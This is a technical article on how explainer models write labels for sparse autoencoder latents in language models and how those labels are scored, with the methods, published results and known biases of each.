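# Automated labelling and filtering of sparse autoencoder latents, and how reliable the labels are

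## What sparse autoencoder latents are and why they need labels

Automated labelling of sparse autoencoder latents is a technique in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction, together with the number that measures how strongly it is present, is a latent. Many latents seem to track something a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But latents come without names, and there can be millions of them, so researchers have a second language model, the explainer, read text on which a latent is active and write a short label. They use the labels to look for concepts inside a model, to steer its output and to analyse large collections of text. These uses depend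 on the labels being right, which is hard to check.

### Activation vectors and polysemantic neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of moderate size, this list has 5,120 entries. The vector encodes what the model has computed so far from that token and the ones before it, and later layers use it to predict the next token. Most of the SAEs discussed below read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Some instead read the MLP, the block of artificial neurons inside a layer.

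Researchers can record every neuron in a network and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. But neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can mean different things in different contexts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that fires on several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

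The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which can work because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts. Bricken and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on a shortage of neurons. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower.

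### How an SAE splits up an activation vector

If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, one can search for the combinations directly. An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which documents Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries goes through two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

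$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder output $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is that latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results. Training pushes this sum, $\hat{x}$, towards $x$.

With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild a vector, so the method needs a further constraint, which is sparsity: only a few latents may be active at once. Early SAEs used for $\sigma$ the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and minimised

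$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the second term charges the network for every bit of activation it uses. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the charge and simply kept the $k$ largest activations on each token, a design known as TopK. The Gemma 3 SAEs use JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) sets $k$ to 50 or 100. For Qwen3.5-27B each dictionary has about 80,000 latents, so on any given token at least 99.8 per cent of them sit at zero.

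A latent fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the toy example of a latent 42 that fires on text about dogs. Many papers call latents "features". McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" also refers to the concepts that researchers suppose the model itself uses, and nobody has established that latents match those concepts.

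The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but does not include meaning. A trained latent consists of encoder weights, a bias, a direction and an index number. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet whose identifier is 34M/31164353. The only way to learn what a latent tracks is to run text through the model and see where the latent fires, or to change its activation and see what the model does.

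### Activating examples and the activation distribution

A snippet is an activating example for a latent if the latent fires on it, and a non-activating example otherwise. Over a large corpus, a latent's activations above zero range from very weak to its maximum. To cover this whole range, researchers often sort the activating examples by strength and split them into ten groups of equal size, called activation deciles. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, test each label on ten examples from every decile. Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range between zero and the maximum into 11 intervals of equal width. If most of a latent's activations are weak, they fill most of the deciles but only a few of the intervals, so the two methods can give weak activations quite different weight.

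The choice matters because a latent can respond to different things at different activation strengths. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the one-layer model's training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which its Arabic-script latent fires. That share is 25 per cent where the latent is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation is above 5. Similarly, the Golden Gate latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that naming the latent after its top examples gives a false sense of security, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the latent is active.

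Bricken and colleagues argue that the meaning of a latent's strong activations matters most, because these move the model's predictions more than weak ones do. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic in a one-layer model, and they offer it as a reasonable conjecture for deeper models. The argument is less reassuring when weak activations count as much as strong ones, as they do when Jiang and colleagues compare datasets by counting the documents in which a latent fires at all.

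### The statistics behind a label's score

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes/no test. They show someone a snippet and the label, ask whether the latent fires, and compare the answers with the recorded activations. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of activating snippets that get a "yes". Precision is the share of snippets with a "yes" that activate the latent. A label can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers every case, so its recall is perfect, but it also covers every other "stop", so its precision is poor. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but poor recall, because it misses "can't stop".

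Balanced accuracy averages the true positive rate with the share of non-activating snippets that the scorer correctly rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adopted this measure in 2024 because its test sets had 50 activating snippets and 20 non-activating ones. A scorer that answers yes every time would get 71 per cent of those right, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

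The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) suits graded answers. It is the probability that a random activating snippet gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes AUROC from a scoring model's odds of answering "Yes" over "No".

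Correlation compares two series of numbers on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely their relationship fits a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. The Pearson correlation between the Arabic latent's activations and a computed Arabic-script score was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

Precision depends on the share of activating snippets in the test. Suppose a label leads a scorer to accept 90 per cent of activating snippets and 10 per cent of the rest. If half the snippets in the test are activating, the label's precision is 0.9. But for a typical latent, activating contexts make up less than 0.01 per cent of ordinary text, according to Paulo and colleagues. If one snippet in 10,000 were activating, the same label would produce roughly a thousand false alarms for each true hit, although its balanced accuracy would still be 0.9.

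### Too many to read

Published dictionaries have grown well past what people can inspect.

| Source | Model | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | About 16,000 to 1 million per SAE |
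| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, one layer | 65,536 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B | About 80,000 on each of 64 layers |

The last row comes to about five million latents for one model at one sparsity setting. A person working full time would need more than 200 years to label them at five minutes each. The largest release, for the Gemma 3 suite, is bigger, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports training over a trillion SAE and related parameters for it.

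Some latents need no label because they never fire. In the largest Claude dictionary, 65 per cent were dead, meaning they never fired over ten million tokens, though Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7 per cent with changes to training. The share also depends on the text. In a Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent never fired on ten million tokens of web text, but only 1 per cent never fired on a corpus closer to the training data.

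People have read comparatively few latents by hand. One of Bricken's co-authors scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were neurons, work that the team called "labor intensive". In EleutherAI's comparison, a person handled 35 latents while models handled 350. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million machine-written labels cost about 200 dollars. The work also has to be repeated for each new model, because researchers currently train and describe a separate dictionary for each one. *SharedSAE* (2026) attempts to avoid this with a single dictionary whose descriptions carry over to models added later.

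### From GPT-2 neurons to SAE latents

Automated labelling began with neurons. In May 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read text marked with a neuron's activations and write an explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and each explanation was scored by how closely the predictions matched the actual activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. In September 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations.

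Neurons were hard to label partly because no short phrase describes something that fires on both HTTP requests and Korean. SAE latents were a better unit to label. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues ran a similar procedure on latents, with Claude writing the explanations, and Claude predicted the latents' activations much better than those of neurons. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a production model in 2024. The same year, EleutherAI released an open-source pipeline with tests that need less compute and check only whether a latent fires. By 2026 Jiang and colleagues could use 61,521 existing labels for a Llama SAE to analyse text, although they relabelled some latents.

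### No answer key

A program can check whether a latent deserves the label "Arabic script". Unicode defines which characters belong to the script, so the program can mark every token and compare the result with the latent's activations. Bricken and colleagues say they picked such cases because they are easy. The method doesn't work for more abstract meanings, so Templeton and colleagues relied on another model's judgement instead of a definition, asking Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each passage fitted the proposed meaning.

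Researchers know the true features only when they build the data themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on data built from synthetic features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, yet explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the latents are the right units, and a real language model has no list of true features that would expose the failure. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches latents to concepts that people have already marked in the pictures. This allows a partial check, limited to the concepts the annotators thought to mark.

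It is not clear that a complete list of labels could be written. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three, and a still larger dictionary had more base64 latents. The right description of a latent therefore depends partly on how finely the SAE divides concepts. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for, and the same could be true of latents.

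*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis about a latent's behaviour. The evidence for a label is weak if it only fits selected activating examples, and moderate if it predicts whether the latent fires on unseen text, including both positive and negative examples. Stronger evidence requires difficult counterexamples and a label that distinguishes the latent from similar ones. These tests are indirect because they measure how well a label predicts behaviour, and two differently worded labels can predict it equally well.

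## How labels are written and rewritten from activating examples

Most labelling methods ask an explainer what a latent's activating examples have in common. Paulo and colleagues used a version of this method and also measured how changing one part of the procedure affects the labels.

### The standard recipe

Paulo and colleagues first run 10 million tokens of web text through the model in 256-token passages and record where each latent fires. The size and kind of this sample limit which latents they can label. In their Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 30 per cent in an average layer fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 15 per cent. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share of latents that never fired fell from 15 to 5 per cent.

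For each latent, Paulo and colleagues then draw 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. The tokens that activate the latent can be anywhere in the snippet. They put double angle brackets around these tokens and list them again after the snippet, each with its activation strength. The prompt also includes a few worked examples to show the explainer the format. In one of these, the snippets contain idioms such as "over the moon", whose words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9, and the sample label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

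The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. It is instructed to describe the pattern the activating examples share in a short phrase. It may ignore uninformative examples, but it should not list important tokens or offer several possible descriptions.

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with a latent about returning or reversing. Five of its snippets contain the phrases "will return to about its", "will contractively return", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's label begins with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a remark that these often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift. This is roughly right, but all five snippets are more specifically about going back. The label mentions going back only as a frequent case, and its grammatical part doesn't fit "a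 return of responsibility", where "return" is a noun. Someone who used the label to predict where the latent fires might well expect it to fire on "she walked into the room".

Short snippets keep labelling cheap. Forty of them come to 1,280 tokens, and each label costs about 0.02 cents. But a latent that responds to something spread over a long passage will probably get a poor label. Longer snippets would need either fewer examples or a stronger, more expensive explainer, so Paulo and colleagues leave such latents for later work and rely on scoring to find the bad labels.

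An earlier EleutherAI write-up of the pipeline describes another kind of evidence, the tokens that a latent makes the model more likely to produce. To find them, one multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into next-token predictions. EleutherAI considers these tokens useful for sharpening a label because they reflect how the latent affects the output, not only where it fires.

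### Which activating examples to show

A common latent has far more than 40 activating examples, so researchers have to choose which ones to give the explainer. Paulo and colleagues compared using the strongest examples, a random sample of all activating examples, and a sample with equal numbers from each activation decile.

A label written from only a latent's strongest activating examples can be too narrow, as happened with a latent from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. From these examples, the explainer labelled the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. From examples across the whole distribution, it wrote a label that covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The wider label predicted the latent's behaviour much better. In detection, where a scorer uses the label to pick out the snippets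 that activate the latent, it scored 0.93, against 0.74 for the narrow label. In fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked, it scored 0.95, against 0.80. The latent apparently responds to a string of letters as well as to a concept, which the top examples alone did not show.

The opposite happened with a latent from layer 32, whose strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it. This label scored 0.89 for both detection and fuzzing. A random sample led to a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words that signal possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 for detection and 0.57 for fuzzing, hardly better than guessing. This is probably because weaker activations have less in common. An explainer that has to cover all of them describes something every snippet contains, and prepositions and articles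 appear in nearly all English snippets.

Paulo and colleagues say that decile sampling in particular produces labels that are too broad, although their example of such a label comes from random sampling. The two methods had nearly the same median scores over the test set of more than 500 latents, so the breadth of the sample probably matters more than the sampling method.

Labels written from broad samples of activating examples scored slightly better overall than labels written from the strongest examples. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 for decile sampling, 0.76 for random sampling and 0.73 for the strongest examples. Labels from the strongest examples were better at excluding non-activating text but missed more of the weaker activations. The test favoured labels that covered weak activations, because it drew its activating examples equally from all ten deciles. Had Paulo and colleagues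 tested only on strong activations, as earlier work often did, they would not have seen this weakness in the narrower labels. Even on this test set, the strongest examples gave the best labels on another measure, which compares the text embeddings of labels and snippets, with a median of 0.70 against 0.68 and 0.66 for the other two methods.

The right choice therefore depends on whether weak activations matter for how the label will be used. They do, for example, when someone counts every document in which a latent fires.

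### Explainer size, number of examples and chain of thought

The other parts of the procedure affected the scores less than one might expect. The table gives median scores from Paulo and colleagues, who changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe (Llama 70B, 40 examples) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
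| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Without activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Replacing the 70-billion-parameter explainer with one of 8 billion parameters lowered the fuzzing score the most, by about 0.06. But using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, instead of Llama 70B raised the score by almost nothing. Paulo and colleagues note that they had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same snippets.

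Giving the explainer more examples helped only up to 40. Paulo and colleagues also tried chain of thought, in which the explainer reasons in writing before it answers, by listing some of the marked words, noting what the snippets share, and then forming a hypothesis. This made labelling much slower and did not improve the scores, so they left it out of their main experiments. Small changes to the length of the snippets also had little effect.

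Scores vary much more between latents than between these settings. With the standard recipe, the middle half of the latents had fuzzing scores between 0.67 and 0.86, a range of 0.19. Apart from the random label, no setting in the table changes the median by even half that much. This suggests that whether a latent gets a good label depends mostly on the latent. However, all these variants may also share a weakness, since each gives the explainer only one set of activating examples and one attempt.

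### Relabelling latents on the corpus under study

A label describes what a latent fired on in the text the explainer was given. In a different collection of text, the latent may fire on something else. Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to compare datasets. The SAE came with labels that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had written from a large set of chatbot conversations.

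In one test, Jiang and colleagues had a model rewrite chatbot answers in different tones and looked for the latent whose frequency changed the most for each tone. For a casual tone, the latent's existing label was correctly about casual slang. For an organised tone, the label was about transition points between questions and answers in educational content, and for an imaginative tone, it was about groups gathering to share stories. Each latent fired more often on the rewritten answers, so it was responding to some real difference, but the labels for the organised and imaginative tones described that difference poorly.

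Relabelling replaces the old description with one based on the new text. For each latent, Jiang and colleagues take from the corpus ten documents that activate it and ten that don't. They mark every token with an activation above zero, without giving its strength, and ask an explainer model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the most specific and concise property that the activating documents have and the others lack, preferably a single property rather than a list. They also tell the explainer to look at the text before the marked tokens, because an activation depends on the preceding text as well as the token. The explainer returns a short label and a sentence of the form "This document contains X".

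The main difference from the standard recipe is that the explainer also sees non-activating examples. Paulo and colleagues' prompt gives the explainer only text on which the latent fires, so it can choose a property common to nearly all text, such as containing prepositions. Ten documents on which the latent doesn't fire should rule out that label, since they contain prepositions too. Non-activating documents from one's own corpus are especially useful. For example, if every document is a chatbot's answer to a question, "helpful answers to questions" describes both groups, so the explainer has to find something that distinguishes the activating answers from the rest.

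Relabelling a whole dictionary of 65,536 latents this way, with 20 documents for each, would require the explainer to read about 1.3 million documents. For dataset comparison, Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this work by choosing the latents first. For each latent, they compute the share of documents in each dataset on which it fires at least once, and subtract one share from the other. They relabel only the latents with the largest differences above 0.03, up to 200 of them, so the explainer reads at most 4,000 documents.

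This shortcut works because latents are selected using frequencies computed directly from the activations, and labels are needed only to explain what the selected latents mean. When people search for documents by describing a property, however, the system uses the labels to decide which latents are relevant, so it would miss a relevant latent with a bad label. For that task, Jiang and colleagues relabelled every latent, and retrieval improved on text similar to the text used for relabelling.

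Jiang and colleagues allow for the possibility that a new label is still wrong. After relabelling, they give another model the descriptions of the selected latents, each with one activating and one non-activating document, and ask it to summarise them into at most ten differences between the datasets. They warn the model that some descriptions are inaccurate and tell it to disregard any that do not fit the marked tokens. A label based on ten documents from one corpus describes what the latent does in that corpus, and there is no reason to expect it to be a better description of the latent in general.

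### Revising drafts against close counterexamples

Non-activating examples help only if they are similar enough to the activating ones. For the latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", ten random documents where it doesn't fire may not contain the word "stop" at all. The wrong label, "the word stop", would then fit every example. Paulo and colleagues describe the same problem for scoring, where random non-activating text usually can't show whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in a particular context.

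In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to falsify labels by searching for harder counterexamples, which are sentences similar to the activating ones that do not activate the latent. For the latent above, a sentence about a bus stop would be a suitable counterexample. Evaluating with such sentences exposed biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad.

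Ma and colleagues also refine the explainer's first label over several rounds, exploring different revisions as branches of a tree. Each label consists of separate components rather than a single phrase, so that it can describe a polysemantic latent. They found that both changes improved the quality of the labels.

Labelling a latent by its components conflicts with the prompts described above. Paulo and colleagues forbid lists of possible interpretations, and Jiang and colleagues prefer a single property. Those instructions suit latents with one meaning, but the better label for the buffer latent included both cushions and Buffy. If a latent responds to two unrelated things, an explainer that has to give one answer can either leave one out or find a vague description that covers both. A component-based label avoids this choice, but it also makes it easier to present a latent with no clear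 meaning as one with several.

### Labels from decoder directions

All the methods so far infer a latent's meaning from text. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that this describes what the examples have in common, not what the latent represents inside the model. They also object that every new SAE requires another pass over a large corpus and another round of summaries. More elaborate systems still require this work, including SAGE, in which an agent repeatedly proposes, tests and refines explanations.

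Their alternative is to train a language model to put a latent's decoder direction into words. The model, which they call a verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". Partway through its layers, they add the direction to the model's internal state at the last four tokens of the prompt:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h_s$ is the state at token $s$, $\hat{v}$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the states at those tokens. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention and is usually 0.2, which makes the added vector a fifth as long as a typical state. The verbalizer then completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens. It gets no activating examples, so only the direction differs from one latent to the next.

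An ordinary model is very bad at this. To train it, Meng and colleagues took existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, and used another model to filter out the poor ones. They fine-tuned the layers after the point of injection to produce the right label for each direction. They left the earlier layers unchanged so that the directions kept their meaning. For the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, training took about two hours on four GPUs.

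The evaluation used latents that the verbalizer had not seen in training. A judge model decided whether each new label agreed with the one from Neuronpedia. The table shows the percentage of agreement for Gemma 3 27B on three sets of latents. The first set met the filter's ordinary standard, and the other two met a stricter one. The third set contains only latents with low index numbers, which the training of these SAEs prioritises.

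| Verbalizer | Ordinary standard | Strict standard | Strict, low index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Trained on 1,500 labels | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| Trained on 48,000 labels | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

A little training makes a large difference, which suggests that the model already has most of what it needs to interpret the directions. Model size and the SAE's depth also matter. No verbalizer based on the 1-billion-parameter model scored above 20 per cent on the ordinary set. With the 27-billion-parameter model, agreement fell to about 27 per cent for an SAE at layer 53, where fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words.

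Without further training, the verbalizer also reached 64.4 per cent on the ordinary set for a smaller SAE dictionary from the same layer of the same model. For SAEs from other models, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map from one model's activation space to the other's. With this map, the 27-billion-parameter verbalizer labelled latents of the 1-billion-parameter model slightly better than that model's own verbalizer, with 18.2 per cent agreement against 17.6. It did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's own verbalizer on that model's latents, with 32.8 per cent against 37.6.

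These numbers measure agreement with earlier labels, not correctness. The judge also accepts a label that is a subset or superset of the reference, or strongly associated with it, so a label can count as a match even if it is far too broad. The test sets leave out the latents that failed the filter, which are presumably the hardest to label. However, some disagreements may be due to a poor reference label. For one latent, the Neuronpedia label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's is "forever". The strongest activation is on the word "forever" in every example, so the verbalizer's label is more precise. Meng and colleagues selected this case to illustrate the point and do not report how often it happens.

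The method also may not be fully independent of activating examples, because the labels used to train the verbalizer came from top-activating ones. The verbalizer therefore learns to imitate those labels, including their narrowness. The decoder direction also leaves out the encoder, which determines when the latent fires. A label based on the direction alone could describe a latent's meaning well and still be a poor guide to which snippets activate it. Meng and colleagues did not test this, since none of their scores compares a new label with activations.

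They do offer some evidence that the verbalizer reads directions and has not just memorised phrases. When they injected the direction of a latent for love and enthusiasm along with that of a latent for coffee, it produced "love of coffee". When they reversed the direction of a latent labelled "lessons learned", the output changed to "lesson plan". These examples are suggestive, but they were again selected.

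### Labels from natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also turns internal states into text, but its training requires no labels for latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises

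$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Since the description is all that the reconstructor gets, a good reconstruction requires a description that carries information about the vector.

This objective does not ensure that the description is readable or true. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. The reconstructions then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

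The method was meant for whole activation vectors, which combine many latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) instead gave the verbalizer the vector of a single latent. This sometimes produced a reasonable explanation that matched the latent's top-activating examples. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and say they have no idea why it sometimes works. If it could be made reliable, it would be useful because the verbalizer costs less to run than a frontier model and nobody has to decide which examples to show or how to word the prompt.

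The main risk is confabulation, where the verbalizer makes up details. For instance, given a text about Korean historical records, it claimed that the text referred to a particular chronicle that was not mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specifics, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes. A theme may be enough to tell a latent about history from one about cooking, but a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of latents will have many about history, and labels need accurate details to tell those apart.

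The forum post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* tested an indirect way of writing labels on 40 latents of a Gemma 3 SAE. It cut each latent's top-activating examples off at the token where the latent was most active, used an NLA to describe the model's activation at that point, and asked an explainer to find the common pattern in the descriptions. It then compared these labels with ones written in the usual way from the top five examples. The two methods scored about the same on the next ten examples, but both were close to chance.

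Both methods failed this test, so it cannot show which is better. For example, one latent's top three examples are about selling things on Redbubble, an online marketplace. The usual method produced a label about Redbubble, and the NLA method produced one about e-commerce listings and selling guides. Neither label fits the seventh example, a note about a software fix, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit. The author blames the failure on writing labels from the top five examples and testing them on lower-ranked ones. That may be part of the reason, but the sixth to fifteenth strongest examples are still near the top of the distribution. Many of these latents may have no consistent meaning. Meng and colleagues found no coherent pattern in most of the latents they checked by hand in a similar SAE for the same model.

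*explaining sae features with foreign natural language* tests whether a verbalizer for one model can describe latents from another. Its author used 1,000 sentences to fit a linear map from Qwen2.5-7B's activations to Gemma 3 27B's, then applied the map to 45 Qwen latents and had Gemma's verbalizer describe the results. These descriptions were closer to the Qwen verbalizer's descriptions of the same latents than to its descriptions of the other latents, by 0.16 in cosine similarity. The difference rose to 0.21 when the author mixed each mapped latent with an average Gemma activation to make it more like the vectors the verbalizer was trained on.

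The transfer preserves only part of the meaning. One Qwen latent had the Neuronpedia label "food and recipes", but after the mapping, Gemma's verbalizer described it as being about preparing mushrooms. A judge that accepts subsets, like the one Meng and colleagues used, could count this as agreement, but anyone relying on the new label would expect the latent not to activate on a recipe for bread.

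## How labels are scored

A good label lets someone predict where the latent fires, so researchers score labels by testing those predictions. They give another model, the scorer, the label but not the latent's activations, then compare its answers with the recorded activations. The methods differ in what the scorer has to predict, and a bad label can fail one method but pass another.

### Simulation

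OpenAI introduced a scoring method called simulation in 2023 for GPT-2's neurons. The scorer uses the label to predict how active the neuron is on each token of a text, on a scale from 0 to 10. OpenAI's code (*neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*) then averages the values on this scale, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one. If the scorer gives probabilities of 10 per cent to 0, 70 per cent to 1 and 20 per cent to 2, the simulated activation is 1.1.

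The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages. The sums run over the tokens of all snippets pooled together, which gives a different result from averaging one correlation per snippet. If a neuron is inactive throughout a snippet, the correlation for that snippet is undefined because the true activations don't vary, so an average would have to leave it out. Pooling includes the snippet, so predicting activity on it lowers the score.

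The score depends heavily on which snippets go into the pool. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability* that neurons fire too rarely for a random sample to represent their activity well. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random snippets, and this "top-and-random" sampling became standard.

Scoring on a mixture of top-activating and random text favours labels that are too broad. For the latent that fires on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop", a scorer given the label "the word stop" would mark every "stop". EleutherAI notes that the scorer could still reach a high correlation. This is because the top-activating half of the sample contains the right kind of "stop", and the random half probably contains few of any kind.

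Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured this bias on units from vision and language models. They started from the correct concept for each unit, doubled the number of inputs marked as containing it by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell. The correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of units with uniform sampling, but for only 60 per cent with top-and-random sampling. They think this explains why the GPT-4 explanations examined in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had very high simulation scores but did rather poorly on a measure that combines precision and recall.

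### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that whether a latent fires matters more than how strongly. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so someone who knew only when it fires could account for most of its variance by guessing its average strength each time. Their main scores are therefore based on yes/no questions.

In detection, the scorer sees the label and five snippets in random order, and marks each snippet 1 if it fits the label or 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of correct answers, or the balanced accuracy if the numbers of activating and non-activating snippets differ. The scorer has to decide how broadly to read the label, and even the people who write the prompt can be unsure. One worked example in the prompt has the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the sample answer, a snippet about a tackle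 and a guard is marked 1, but one about a defensive end is marked 0, though all three are football positions.

Detection doesn't require the scorer to find the token that activates the latent. A label that describes the general subject of the snippets can therefore score well even if it is wrong about what the latent responds to in them.

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the specific tokens that activate a latent. The scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked by double angle brackets and has to judge whether every marked token fits the label. In EleutherAI's original version, seven activating examples come from each activation decile. Five have the activating tokens marked, and two have randomly chosen non-activating tokens marked instead. The number of tokens marked in those two matches the average number of activating tokens per example. Since the wrongly marked snippets also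 activate the latent, the scorer can't succeed just by recognising their subject.

When EleutherAI inspected fuzzing results by hand, the scorer did well on correctly marked snippets but "utterly" failed to recognise the wrongly marked ones, perhaps because the task was too hard for Llama 3 70B. A fuzzing score from a weak scorer may therefore partly measure the scorer's tendency to judge markings correct.

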